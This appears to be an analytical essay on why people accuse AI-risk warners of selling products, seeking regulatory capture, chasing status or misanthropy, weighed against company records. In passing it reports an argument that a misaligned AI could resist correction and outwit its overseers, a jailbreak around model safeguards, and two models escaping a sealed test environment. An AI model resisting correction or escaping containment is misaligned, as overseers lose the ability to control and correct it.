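# Why people are cynical about AI risk: social media dynamics or substantive evidence

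## What the accusations say and what needs explaining

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it could end humanity. Cynics about AI risk explain such a warning by the speaker's selfish or hostile motives instead of by the reasons the speaker gives. They may say that an executive has a product to sell or a rival to shut out, that a professor enjoys the attention, or that a campaigner does not much care for human beings.

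Such replies were common on opinion pages in September 2026, and writers disagree about what causes them. The people who give the warnings may have earned the distrust. Social media may reward and spread accusations, or rival camps may think the worst of each other, as they usually do. None of these explanations would settle whether AI is dangerous.

### The warning and the people who give it

AI existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the term mainly for extinction, while the philosopher Toby Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia.

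Swoboda and colleagues find two routes to disaster in the literature. The first is through accidents or malicious people, for instance when a small group uses an AI system's expert knowledge to make a pathogen. The second gets more attention, though every step of it has doubters. It starts from the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what its makers want. King Midas had the same difficulty when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. A system with a slightly wrong goal would still do better at that goal by staying switched on and gathering resources, so it might resist correction. If it could also repeatedly improve its own design, it might eventually outwit the people trying to stop it.

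A warner is anyone who says publicly that AI poses an existential risk. Opponents often say "doomer" instead. Warners have different jobs and stand to gain different things.

Company heads have the most obvious interest. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called for slower development in September 2026. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that his company was winning the race and preparing to list its shares at the time. Researchers inside the companies draw salaries and often hold shares too. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He put the chance of AI-driven extinction within a decade above 10 percent, as Richard Seymour reports in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

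Academics such as Yoshua Bengio have no chatbot to sell, though they do have reputations to keep up and research to fund. Geoffrey Hinton is an academic who also worked at Google until 2023, when he left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Campaigners want the companies to stop. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes posters by the protest group Stop AI that read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". A campaign depends on attention and donations, and a calmer poster might bring in less of both. So an accusation that fits a chief executive may make no sense when made against a protester.

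### Doubting the argument and doubting the speaker

Scepticism about AI risk means doubting the risk because of the arguments and evidence, without making any claim about people's motives. A sceptic might say, "Language models have no goals of their own, so they have no reason to fight us." Whether that is right doesn't depend on the motives of the people who warn about AI. A cynic might say, "He only tells us it could kill everyone because he has shares to sell." That could be true of the man even if AI is dangerous.

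In practice people shift between the two, and they disagree about who has done so. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He stood by his view that most of the doomsday scenarios are preposterous, and added that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person". Alexander thought Pinker had attacked people. He complained in a post that Pinker had made or passed on claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. Pinker, who quotes the post, said he was puzzled.

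### The four charges

The charge that a warning is a sales pitch rests on the inference that a machine strong enough to destroy civilisation must be strong enough to do office work. Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, asked on 9 October 2026, "what could be more powerful than an extinction-level technology?" Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks that the warnings help to sell the product whether or not the warners intend it. He also thinks the risks may be real, and he does not accuse anyone of lying. Seymour, too, accepts that Hubinger believes what he says.

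The sales-pitch charge is therefore two charges, one about the effects of warnings and one about the motives of the people who give them. Only the second is cynicism in the strict sense, though readers who see "sales pitch" in a headline will probably take it either way. The claim about effects is open to question. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They think it more likely that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry.

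Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or its leading firms, shapes rules to its own advantage. Suppose a government requires a licence to build powerful AI. A large company can pay the lawyers and testers, but a start-up, or a group that gives its software away, may not be able to. On this account, companies use fear to get the licence law passed. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this on 14 October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he thought was hurting start-ups.

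Critics also make nearly the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction protects companies from regulation by drawing attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms and lost privacy. Swoboda and colleagues trace a version of this complaint to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which linked doomsday talk to weaker calls for regulation. A company could in principle want strict rules about distant dangers and loose ones about present harms, but someone who accuses it of both seeking and avoiding regulation needs to explain which rules it wants.

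Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who also invests in AI start-ups, offered a psychological explanation, based on status, for why knowledgeable people take extreme positions. In his letter for the 30 October 2024 issue of The Batch (2024), a newsletter on AI, he wrote that he had watched some of them begin with mild statements and then grow more alarmist as "attention, praise or other rewards" came in. People who become more alarmist in this way may believe everything they say, so proving their sincerity would do little to refute the charge.

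The charge of misanthropy is that people who warn about AI risk do not much like or value the people now alive. Often the charge is the softer one of indifference. On 9 October 2023 the security expert Bruce Schneier posted *AI Risks*, an essay he had written with Nathan Sanders. Schneier and Sanders (2023) wrote about longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions: "A dogmatic long-termer would willingly sacrifice the well-being of people today". They were describing what this view leads to at its extreme, and they named no one who had made the sacrifice. A reader commented that climate policy also requires people to give something up now to prevent a later catastrophe, and that few would call this a scandal.

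### From dismissing the idea to accusing the speaker

The worry is older than the companies. The mathematician Irving John Good described a self-improving machine in 1965. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), Amodei was discussing the danger with other worried people in October 2013, before he worked in technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and OpenAI's founders cited similar fears when they started it in 2015.

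Early opponents seem to have mocked or dismissed the idea of AI risk more than they accused the people who believed in it. Pinker is a typical example. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) traces his public scepticism to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, most people who warned about AI risk had little to sell.

In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for a different complaint. Vinsel defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Jacobin). The complaint is that critics of a technology accept its makers' claims about how powerful it is, and so advertise them. Critics can do this in good faith and with no link to the makers. Journalists at Vice applied the term to talk of AI launching nuclear weapons. Its meaning has since changed. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*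 (Jones, 2026) uses it for the industry's own exaggerated self-criticism, so the complaint there is about scheming insiders rather than careless critics.

In 2023, accusations became as common as ridicule. In March, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others called in an open letter for a pause in the development of more powerful systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Technology executives, academics, politicians and philanthropists signed it. Within weeks Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on the harms of present-day AI, was calling such talk a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies.

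By October, Ng was telling an Australian newspaper that some large firms spread fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open software (SiliconANGLE, 2023). President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of that month. A week later, TheWrap covered the pushback from Ng and Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, under the approving headline *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*.

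The largest wave came in autumn 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning over the danger, and the post went viral. By 12 September Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, had described a billionaires' campaign to profit from panic. Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace that weekend, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk both welcomed it. More replies followed almost daily. On 14 September Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. The next day Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accused the firms of using unproven warnings to restrict smaller rivals. Seymour's article in the socialist magazine Jacobin came out on 16 September. On 18 September The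 Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), written for conservative readers, accused the companies of seeking relief from antitrust law to form a cartel.

The political left was divided. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. By 15 October the suspicion was familiar enough for Alexander to write a long rebuttal, calling regulatory capture the most popular of the cynical stories.

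### Two meanings of "substantive evidence"

"Substantive evidence" for cynicism can mean evidence about the motives of people who warn about AI risk or evidence about the danger itself. Evidence about motives includes what these people own, what laws they lobby for, whether they kept past promises, and what they said before they had anything to sell. Evidence about the danger includes how AI systems behave in tests and whether the argument about wrong goals is sound.

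The first kind, evidence about motives, helps a listener judge how far to trust someone who warns about AI, but it reveals very little about the machines. The campaigners Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that executives may exploit talk of danger, but reply that anyone who wants to know whether the technology is dangerous has to study the technology. That is right, but most people cannot study it and have to decide whom to believe, so evidence about motives is often the only kind they can use.

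A person can distrust the people giving a warning and still believe it, because the two kinds of evidence are separate. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* comes close to that position, treating the companies as ruthless and AI as a source of catastrophic harm while leaving extinction an open question. Seymour, by contrast, trusts the sincerity of the insiders he discusses but rejects their argument, because he thinks a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat. Wennerberg presumes that safety researchers mean what they say and declines to judge whether they are right. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine but still would not let him set the pace for the industry.

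### What each explanation predicts

The evidence explanation is that people are cynical mainly because the conduct and record of those warning about AI risk give grounds for it. This explanation relies on the first kind of evidence, about motives, and could be correct even if AI were extremely dangerous. The social media explanation is that cynicism exists mainly because online platforms reward and spread accusations about motives, in large part through engagement ranking, the practice of ordering a feed by predicted clicks, replies and shares. The group-conflict explanation is that cynicism comes mainly from rivalry between camps and from common habits of judging opponents' motives, online or off.

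The three views lead to different expectations, most clearly when someone warning about AI risk sends a costly signal. A costly signal is an act, such as giving up a well-paid job, that is evidence of sincerity because it would be expensive for someone who didn't mean what they said.

| | Evidence explanation | Social media explanation | Group-conflict explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does cynicism appear? | After warners act in self-serving ways or break promises | When accusing posts spread, and more on platforms that rank by engagement | Whenever camps compete for influence, with or without social media |
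| Who holds it? | People who know the warners' record | Heavy users of platforms where the charge circulates | Members of rival camps, each about the other |
| Does it follow the facts about a given warner? | Yes: weaker against those with nothing to sell | Hardly: the catchiest charge goes to everyone | Hardly: the warner's side matters more |
| Does it fade when a warner pays a price? | Yes, once people learn of the price | Little, if accusations still travel further than corrections | Among neutrals perhaps; opponents look for another motive |

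Timing is the weakest of these tests. In September 2026 a viral post, an essay by a chief executive whose company planned to list shares, and a dispute over new rules all arrived within a week, so a burst of cynicism then fits all three explanations. The causes may also work together, since a company's record may prompt an accusation that a platform then spreads to people already inclined to believe it. The tests in the lower two rows separate the explanations better. It would count against the evidence explanation if people accused a campaigner with no product of trying to sell one, and against the other two if people dropped the accusation on learning that someone warning about AI risk had given up a fortune.

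## The case that distrust of AI companies' warnings is earned

Cynics can point to better evidence against AI companies than against professors or protesters. The companies have products to sell and investors to please, and anyone can compare their public promises with what they do later. If evidence explains distrust of any group's warnings about AI, it should explain distrust of theirs.

### How a warning could sell a product

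Manufacturers do not usually announce that their products might kill people. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report that its F-150 pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Newport finds the idea absurd and thinks some AI companies talk in exactly this way. The comparison is imperfect because a fire risk makes a truck worse, while an AI system's danger can come from a skill that customers pay for. A system that could break into a bank is a better programmer than one that couldn't.

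In the sales-pitch argument, which builds on that difference, danger is a sign of useful power. Investors might still avoid something lethal, so a company must also give them a reason to go ahead and a reason to choose it over its rivals. In Jacobin, Richard Seymour finds both in insiders' claim that less scrupulous people will build the technology anyway, so conscientious people had better do it. "The risk is the justification", he writes. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* says that talk of danger suggests only a few companies can build AI safely, which helps those companies raise money even while it frightens consumers.

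Serazio explains why AI companies would need so strong a pitch. AI costs a fortune to build, and its business model is still speculative. The investment pays off only if people use AI in nearly everything they do, and they will do that only if they think it is extraordinarily good. Serazio also studied more than seventy AI commercials, whose themes include empowerment and efficiency. The companies therefore seem to prefer a cheerful message when they advertise to consumers. If warnings of danger help sell AI, they probably do so with investors and big business customers.

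The timing of Anthropic's warnings is poor evidence for or against the claim that they are meant to attract investors. On 27 January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 19,000-word essay that called AI a "serious civilisational challenge" (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*). The next month the company raised $30 billion. But in October 2024 Amodei had published a long essay on how wonderful AI could make the world, and a month later Amazon invested another $4 billion in the company. Revenue growth also gave investors a plainer reason to buy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $1 billion at the end of 2024, $9 billion a year later and $30 billion in April 2026. A company growing that fast hardly needs to frighten anyone into investing, though it may have needed a good story more when it was small.

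Warnings may also help the companies when the people giving them want the opposite. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, says in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that independent campaigners gave the makers of language models "essentially free publicity" by insisting that the technology was about to change the world. He thinks they also helped convince the White House that the models were critical to the nation's survival. He grants that most of them meant well. If he is right, their warnings helped sell the product even though they weren't trying to sell it.

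### How a warning could shape the rules

According to the regulatory capture argument, fear of AI helps AI companies shape their own regulation. Frightened legislators want to act, but few of them understand the technology, so they ask people who do. Many of those people work for the leading companies, which can then recommend tests they already run.

OpenAI's conduct is the best-known example. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the government should set up an agency to license the most capable AI systems, but that the rules should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects. A month later, Time magazine's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed a paper that the company had sent to European officials in September 2022. The European Union was then drafting its AI Act, and some lawmakers wanted to class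 general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3 as high-risk, which would have made them subject to strict rules on documentation and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class such systems as high-risk by default.

Someone could honestly hold both positions, since GPT-3 was weak by later standards and a person may fear future systems without fearing those already on sale. But both positions also suited OpenAI, which was asking for licences on systems that mostly did not exist yet and lighter duties on the one it was selling. The complaints that AI companies seek regulation and that they avoid it could both be true of OpenAI.

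In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have put safety duties on the developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded nearly all start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic gave guarded support after legislators amended it, and the governor vetoed it. A cynic can fairly accuse OpenAI of hypocrisy for asking for regulation and then opposing this bill. But that opposition fits badly with the theory that the company was spreading fear to get laws passed.

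Anthropic's experience in June 2026 fits that theory even less well. David Sacks had accused the company of using fear to get the rules it wanted. On 12 June the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The order followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that let users scan software for weaknesses. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that a rival's model shared it.

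*White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reported on 1 July that access had been restored after a government review. While Anthropic was still fighting the order, OpenAI released an update to its own cybersecurity model. The update scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. In *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), Axios could find no explanation for the difference in treatment.

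Stan thinks Anthropic's warnings were turned against it. That is hard to establish, because the company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. A company can also seek regulatory capture and fail. Still, the order is some evidence against the view that warnings reliably lead to friendly rules.

In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). The letter followed news that two OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Whether pacing would favour the leading firms depends on its design. A shared speed limit would preserve the leader's advantage, while a cap on model capability would let the others catch up.

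### Models too dangerous to release

As early as February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write a few paragraphs of passable English. OpenAI explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. It released a small version first and larger ones over the following months. In August two young computer scientists built their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

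The timing looks bad for OpenAI. The headlines about a dangerous machine appeared in February, the company set up a profit-making arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment from the start, and its stated fear was spam rather than extinction. It overestimated the harm, or at least how soon the harm would arrive, but that falls well short of showing that it made the fear up.

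Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and seven years later his own company, Anthropic, made a similar decision with much more at stake. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic, Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. The company gave access to members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that the 244-page model card, a technical description of the model, was the first Anthropic had published without putting the model on sale.

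Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reports. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, but thought that fear was probably the most effective way to justify keeping control of AI in the hands of "the trustworthy people". He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers a $100 million shelter to customers of their choosing.

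Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes the $100 million in Anthropic's announcement as free credits for the participants, with another $4 million for the security of open-source software. Companies commonly offer free credits to win business customers, and Anthropic had set a price for participants' use of the model. Altman was therefore wrong to treat the $100 million as a charge, but he had a point about Anthropic's commercial interest.

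His own company, OpenAI, then did much the same thing in early May, when it opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). It seems more likely that both companies had built something criminals would want than that both were restricting access as marketing. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, found the security risks credible and thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

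Anthropic did misjudge its lead. It had estimated that a rival would need six to eighteen months to produce a model with similar hacking abilities, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported on 5 May that GPT-5.5 was already beating Mythos on some tasks. So the danger was real, but the announcement's flattering claim about Anthropic's lead was wrong.

Restricting access also gave Anthropic influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) found that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and by early June it had let in more than 200 companies and governments. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had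 considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The release was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, but the speed is harder to defend. Three days after the release, the government issued its order over a way around those safeguards.

### Promises to stop

Broken promises are stronger evidence for cynics than suspicious timing. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. It argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

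That may well be correct, but it was just as correct in 2023, when Anthropic gained a reputation for caution by making the promise. A commitment that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep is weak evidence of sincerity, so people who discounted the company's word after February had a reason to.

Some people who distrust the companies believe in the danger. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, published one calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organisers cited the dropped commitment and that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Rivalry between camps does not easily explain why such a varied group signed.

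Yet that winter, as Marcus tells it, Amodei resisted letting the Pentagon use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in control, and OpenAI signed a contract instead. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This is evidence that the company will sometimes lose business over a principle. But the principle concerned surveillance and weapons, so it is weaker evidence that Anthropic means what it says about extinction.

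On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering ever, according to the Associated Press. Eleven days later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

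Cynics will notice that people who bought shares in the offering paid before they heard about the delay. But the announcement came too late to affect the price either way, so it cannot have been a pitch for that sale. The estimate of two or three days is more damaging, because it means the delay did almost nothing to protect the public. It does not measure what the delay cost Anthropic, though, which matters more as evidence of sincerity. Six weeks could be expensive when rivals release new models every few weeks, but outsiders can't estimate the cost without knowing what Anthropic's computers did in the meantime.

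### Why some companies warn and others do not

If talk of extinction sold AI, every AI company should be tempted to use it, but most of the largest technology firms play down the risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Amazon's Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AI with general human-level abilities arriving soon. In a New Yorker profile that year, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

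This rules out an industry-wide plot. It is a weaker defence of OpenAI and Anthropic, because a tactic can suit some companies and not others. Meta and Amazon had large, profitable businesses that regulators could damage, and they were not under pressure to justify their existence. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so they needed to explain why they were building the same technology. Axios quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, as saying that the warnings were partly about fundraising and partly about the companies "justifying their existence". To be consistent, a cynic should also discount Huang's calm, since he sells chips and has a commercial interest in keeping customers relaxed.

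The founders' best defense is that several of them were worried before they had anything to sell. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, according to the record at openparliament.ca. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Amodei was discussing them in 2013. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

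This reply holds up well for Amodei, who held the view when it earned him nothing and still expresses it. It is weaker for Altman. In November 2023 he said he did not think we were all going to go extinct, and his essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024) left out extinction and named upheaval in the job market as the main drawback. In April 2026 he mocked a competitor's warning, and in September he welcomed the same competitor's call for a slower pace. He may have changed his mind honestly each time. But his warnings softened as his company grew, and listeners can learn little about the technology from statements that vary so much.

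Companies also lose goodwill when they frighten people. Only 26 percent of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively, and several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI by 2028. Axios also cites a CNBC count of 48 data centre projects, worth over $150 billion, that were blocked or delayed in 2025, although local opponents have other reasons too, such as electricity bills.

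The problem with this reply is that the whole industry shares the harm, while the benefit goes to whichever company looks most careful. A firm could therefore gain by scaring the public about AI in general. Anthropic is well placed to do so because much of its income comes from businesses. By April 2026, more than 1,000 companies were each spending over $1 million a year on its models. OpenAI depends more on ordinary consumers using ChatGPT, so the reply is stronger in its case. That may be one reason Altman complained.

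### Whether the products are weaker than claimed

People who accuse AI companies of hype usually also claim that the systems cannot do what the companies say. In an essay from the summer of 2025, Marcus wrote that language models failed at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess, and that they struggled with reasoning and planning. He argued that the risks of human-level AI become relevant only if AI systems "can outcompete human scientists and technologists", and he saw no evidence of them outcompeting people outside menial work.

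In July 2026 Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers, who had no interest in making Anthropic look good, withdrew it the next day.

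Mathematics provides an even clearer example. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which quantities a computer can calculate with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. By Marcus's own standard, the conversation about risk is now relevant.

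Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). That makes it less safe to assume that a system capable of destroying civilisation could also do office work. A system can solve a problem that defeated experts and still make an ordinary firm only somewhat more productive, and investors are paying for the productivity.

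So a cynic can no longer argue that the companies must be lying because the technology is weak. The companies may still have selfish reasons for talking about it, since people often say true things for gain, and a company with a powerful product has more to gain from describing it than a company with a weak one. Anthropic's report on HAWK, for example, was good research that also served as good publicity.

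A proof also does not show that AI could end humanity. In each of these cases, a model pursued a goal that people had given it, whereas the argument for extinction requires a model to pursue a goal nobody intended and then successfully resist correction. Seymour could accept both results without changing his mind, because he thinks talk of a model's "goals" is at best a convenient way to predict its output. The escape before the July letter is more relevant to that dispute than any theorem, because it concerns whether a company can contain its model.

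## The charges of status-seeking and misanthropy against individuals

People who suspect a professor or protester who has no AI model to sell tend to accuse them of status-seeking or misanthropy. Both charges are harder to check than a company's broken promise because they concern private motives.

### Ng's list of incentives

Andrew Ng listed five incentives for spreading fear of AI in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his October 2024 letter in The Batch. Companies that train large models can use fear to burden competitors with regulation, including those that give their models away. Entrepreneurs can use the supposed danger to interest investors. Spreading fear is also an easy way to get attention. It lets a company or legislator pose as the protector against other people's reckless AI. Finally, people who persuade lawmakers to impose safety requirements can then sell compliance services, and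 Ng thought a prominent backer of California's SB 1047 had such a conflict of interest.

Most of the list applies to businesses. Only attention and the role of saviour apply to an ordinary academic or campaigner. Ng blamed the praise he had seen make people more alarmist, and also commitment and consistency bias, which makes people feel obliged to stick to what they have already said in public.

Praise and consistency could explain why someone grows more extreme, but not why that person was worried in the first place. They could equally explain why a professor has spent ten years calling the risk absurd. Testing the idea would require comparing a person's dated statements with the praise that person received, and Ng named nobody. The well-known cases don't obviously fit. Sam Altman's warnings softened as he became famous. Geoffrey Hinton has had as much attention as anyone, yet according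 to a book review in BJGP Life, he readily admits that the risk is unknown and offers a "gut" feeling of 10 to 20 percent only if pushed.

Ng wrote that the motives behind any specific person's actions "are hard to guess", and that he would rather argue about what a policy does. He also declared his own sympathy for open-source software. His letter lists temptations but gives no evidence that any particular person gave in to one.

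### Andreessen's believers and profiteers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was less restrained in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which he published on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), on 6 June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. The essay borrows a story that economists tell about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society. Bootleggers welcomed it because they could get rich selling illegal liquor.

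Andreessen divided people who call for AI regulation into believers and profiteers, and argued that the profiteers usually win. His example was the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He wrote that reformers wanted to break up banks that were too big to fail, and that the same banks are now much larger.

He then also questioned the believers' motives, which he said he would not normally do. He explained the ones who build AI with a remark he attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He wrote that others work as AI safety experts or risk researchers and "are paid to be doomers". He thought the rest had joined a cult, the latest of many movements to expect the end of the world.

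The remark about Oppenheimer is shrewd, because an engineer who expresses fear of having built something that could end civilisation is also telling everyone how important the work is. But the remark doesn't apply to a protester who has built nothing. A paid expert on AI risk does have a reason not to announce that the risk has gone away, just as a cardiologist has a reason not to play down heart disease. People also choose jobs to suit their beliefs, so the pay alone can't show whether the job or the belief came first. Anyone who applies Andreessen's rule consistently will also have to discount Andreessen, since his firm invests in AI companies.

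He conceded that attacking people's motives "isn't sufficient", and he went on in the essay to make the sceptical argument that AI is only mathematics and code, with no wants of its own.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a gentler version of this charge in Undark in 2023. He knew many signers of the extinction statement and thought most of them were genuinely concerned, but he argued that talk of extinction raises the status of the people closest to AI and requires less of them than fixing the bias and errors in their existing products would. A sincere person can benefit this way without trying to.

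### Fame, jobs and grants

People who warn about AI risk do get attention. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and so was the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A post by Evan Hubinger supporting Jacob Coxon drew 37.2 million views in September 2026. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) called the people giving these warnings "fabulous at getting publicity". Some of that publicity was unflattering. By his account, the New York Times Book Review likened Yudkowsky and Soares's book to Scientology.

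Insiders may also be trying to impress each other. Josh Marshall, the editor of the political news site Talking Points Memo, made fun of AI researchers who swap personal estimates of the chance of extinction. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he imagined one declaring himself "a 50+ guy" and another choosing 27 percent just to stand out. Somebody may well behave this way, but Marshall was guessing. In the same post, he warned left-leaning readers against reflexively dismissing the alarm.

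The money is easier to trace. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) listed grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Landau-Taylor criticizes the people who warn about AI risk, so he had no reason to understate the sums. The table compares them with investment in AI.

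| Date | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $30 million | Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit |
| 2023 | $10.5 million | Open Philanthropy's grant to the RAND Corporation for work on AI governance |
| 2023 | $25.2 billion | Investment in generative AI |
| 2024 | About $15 million | Open Philanthropy's funding of small AI policy groups |
| Up to September 2026 | Perhaps $1 billion | Marcus's guess at everything the warners had raised |
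| 2026 | At least $125 billion | Meta's projected capital spending on AI |

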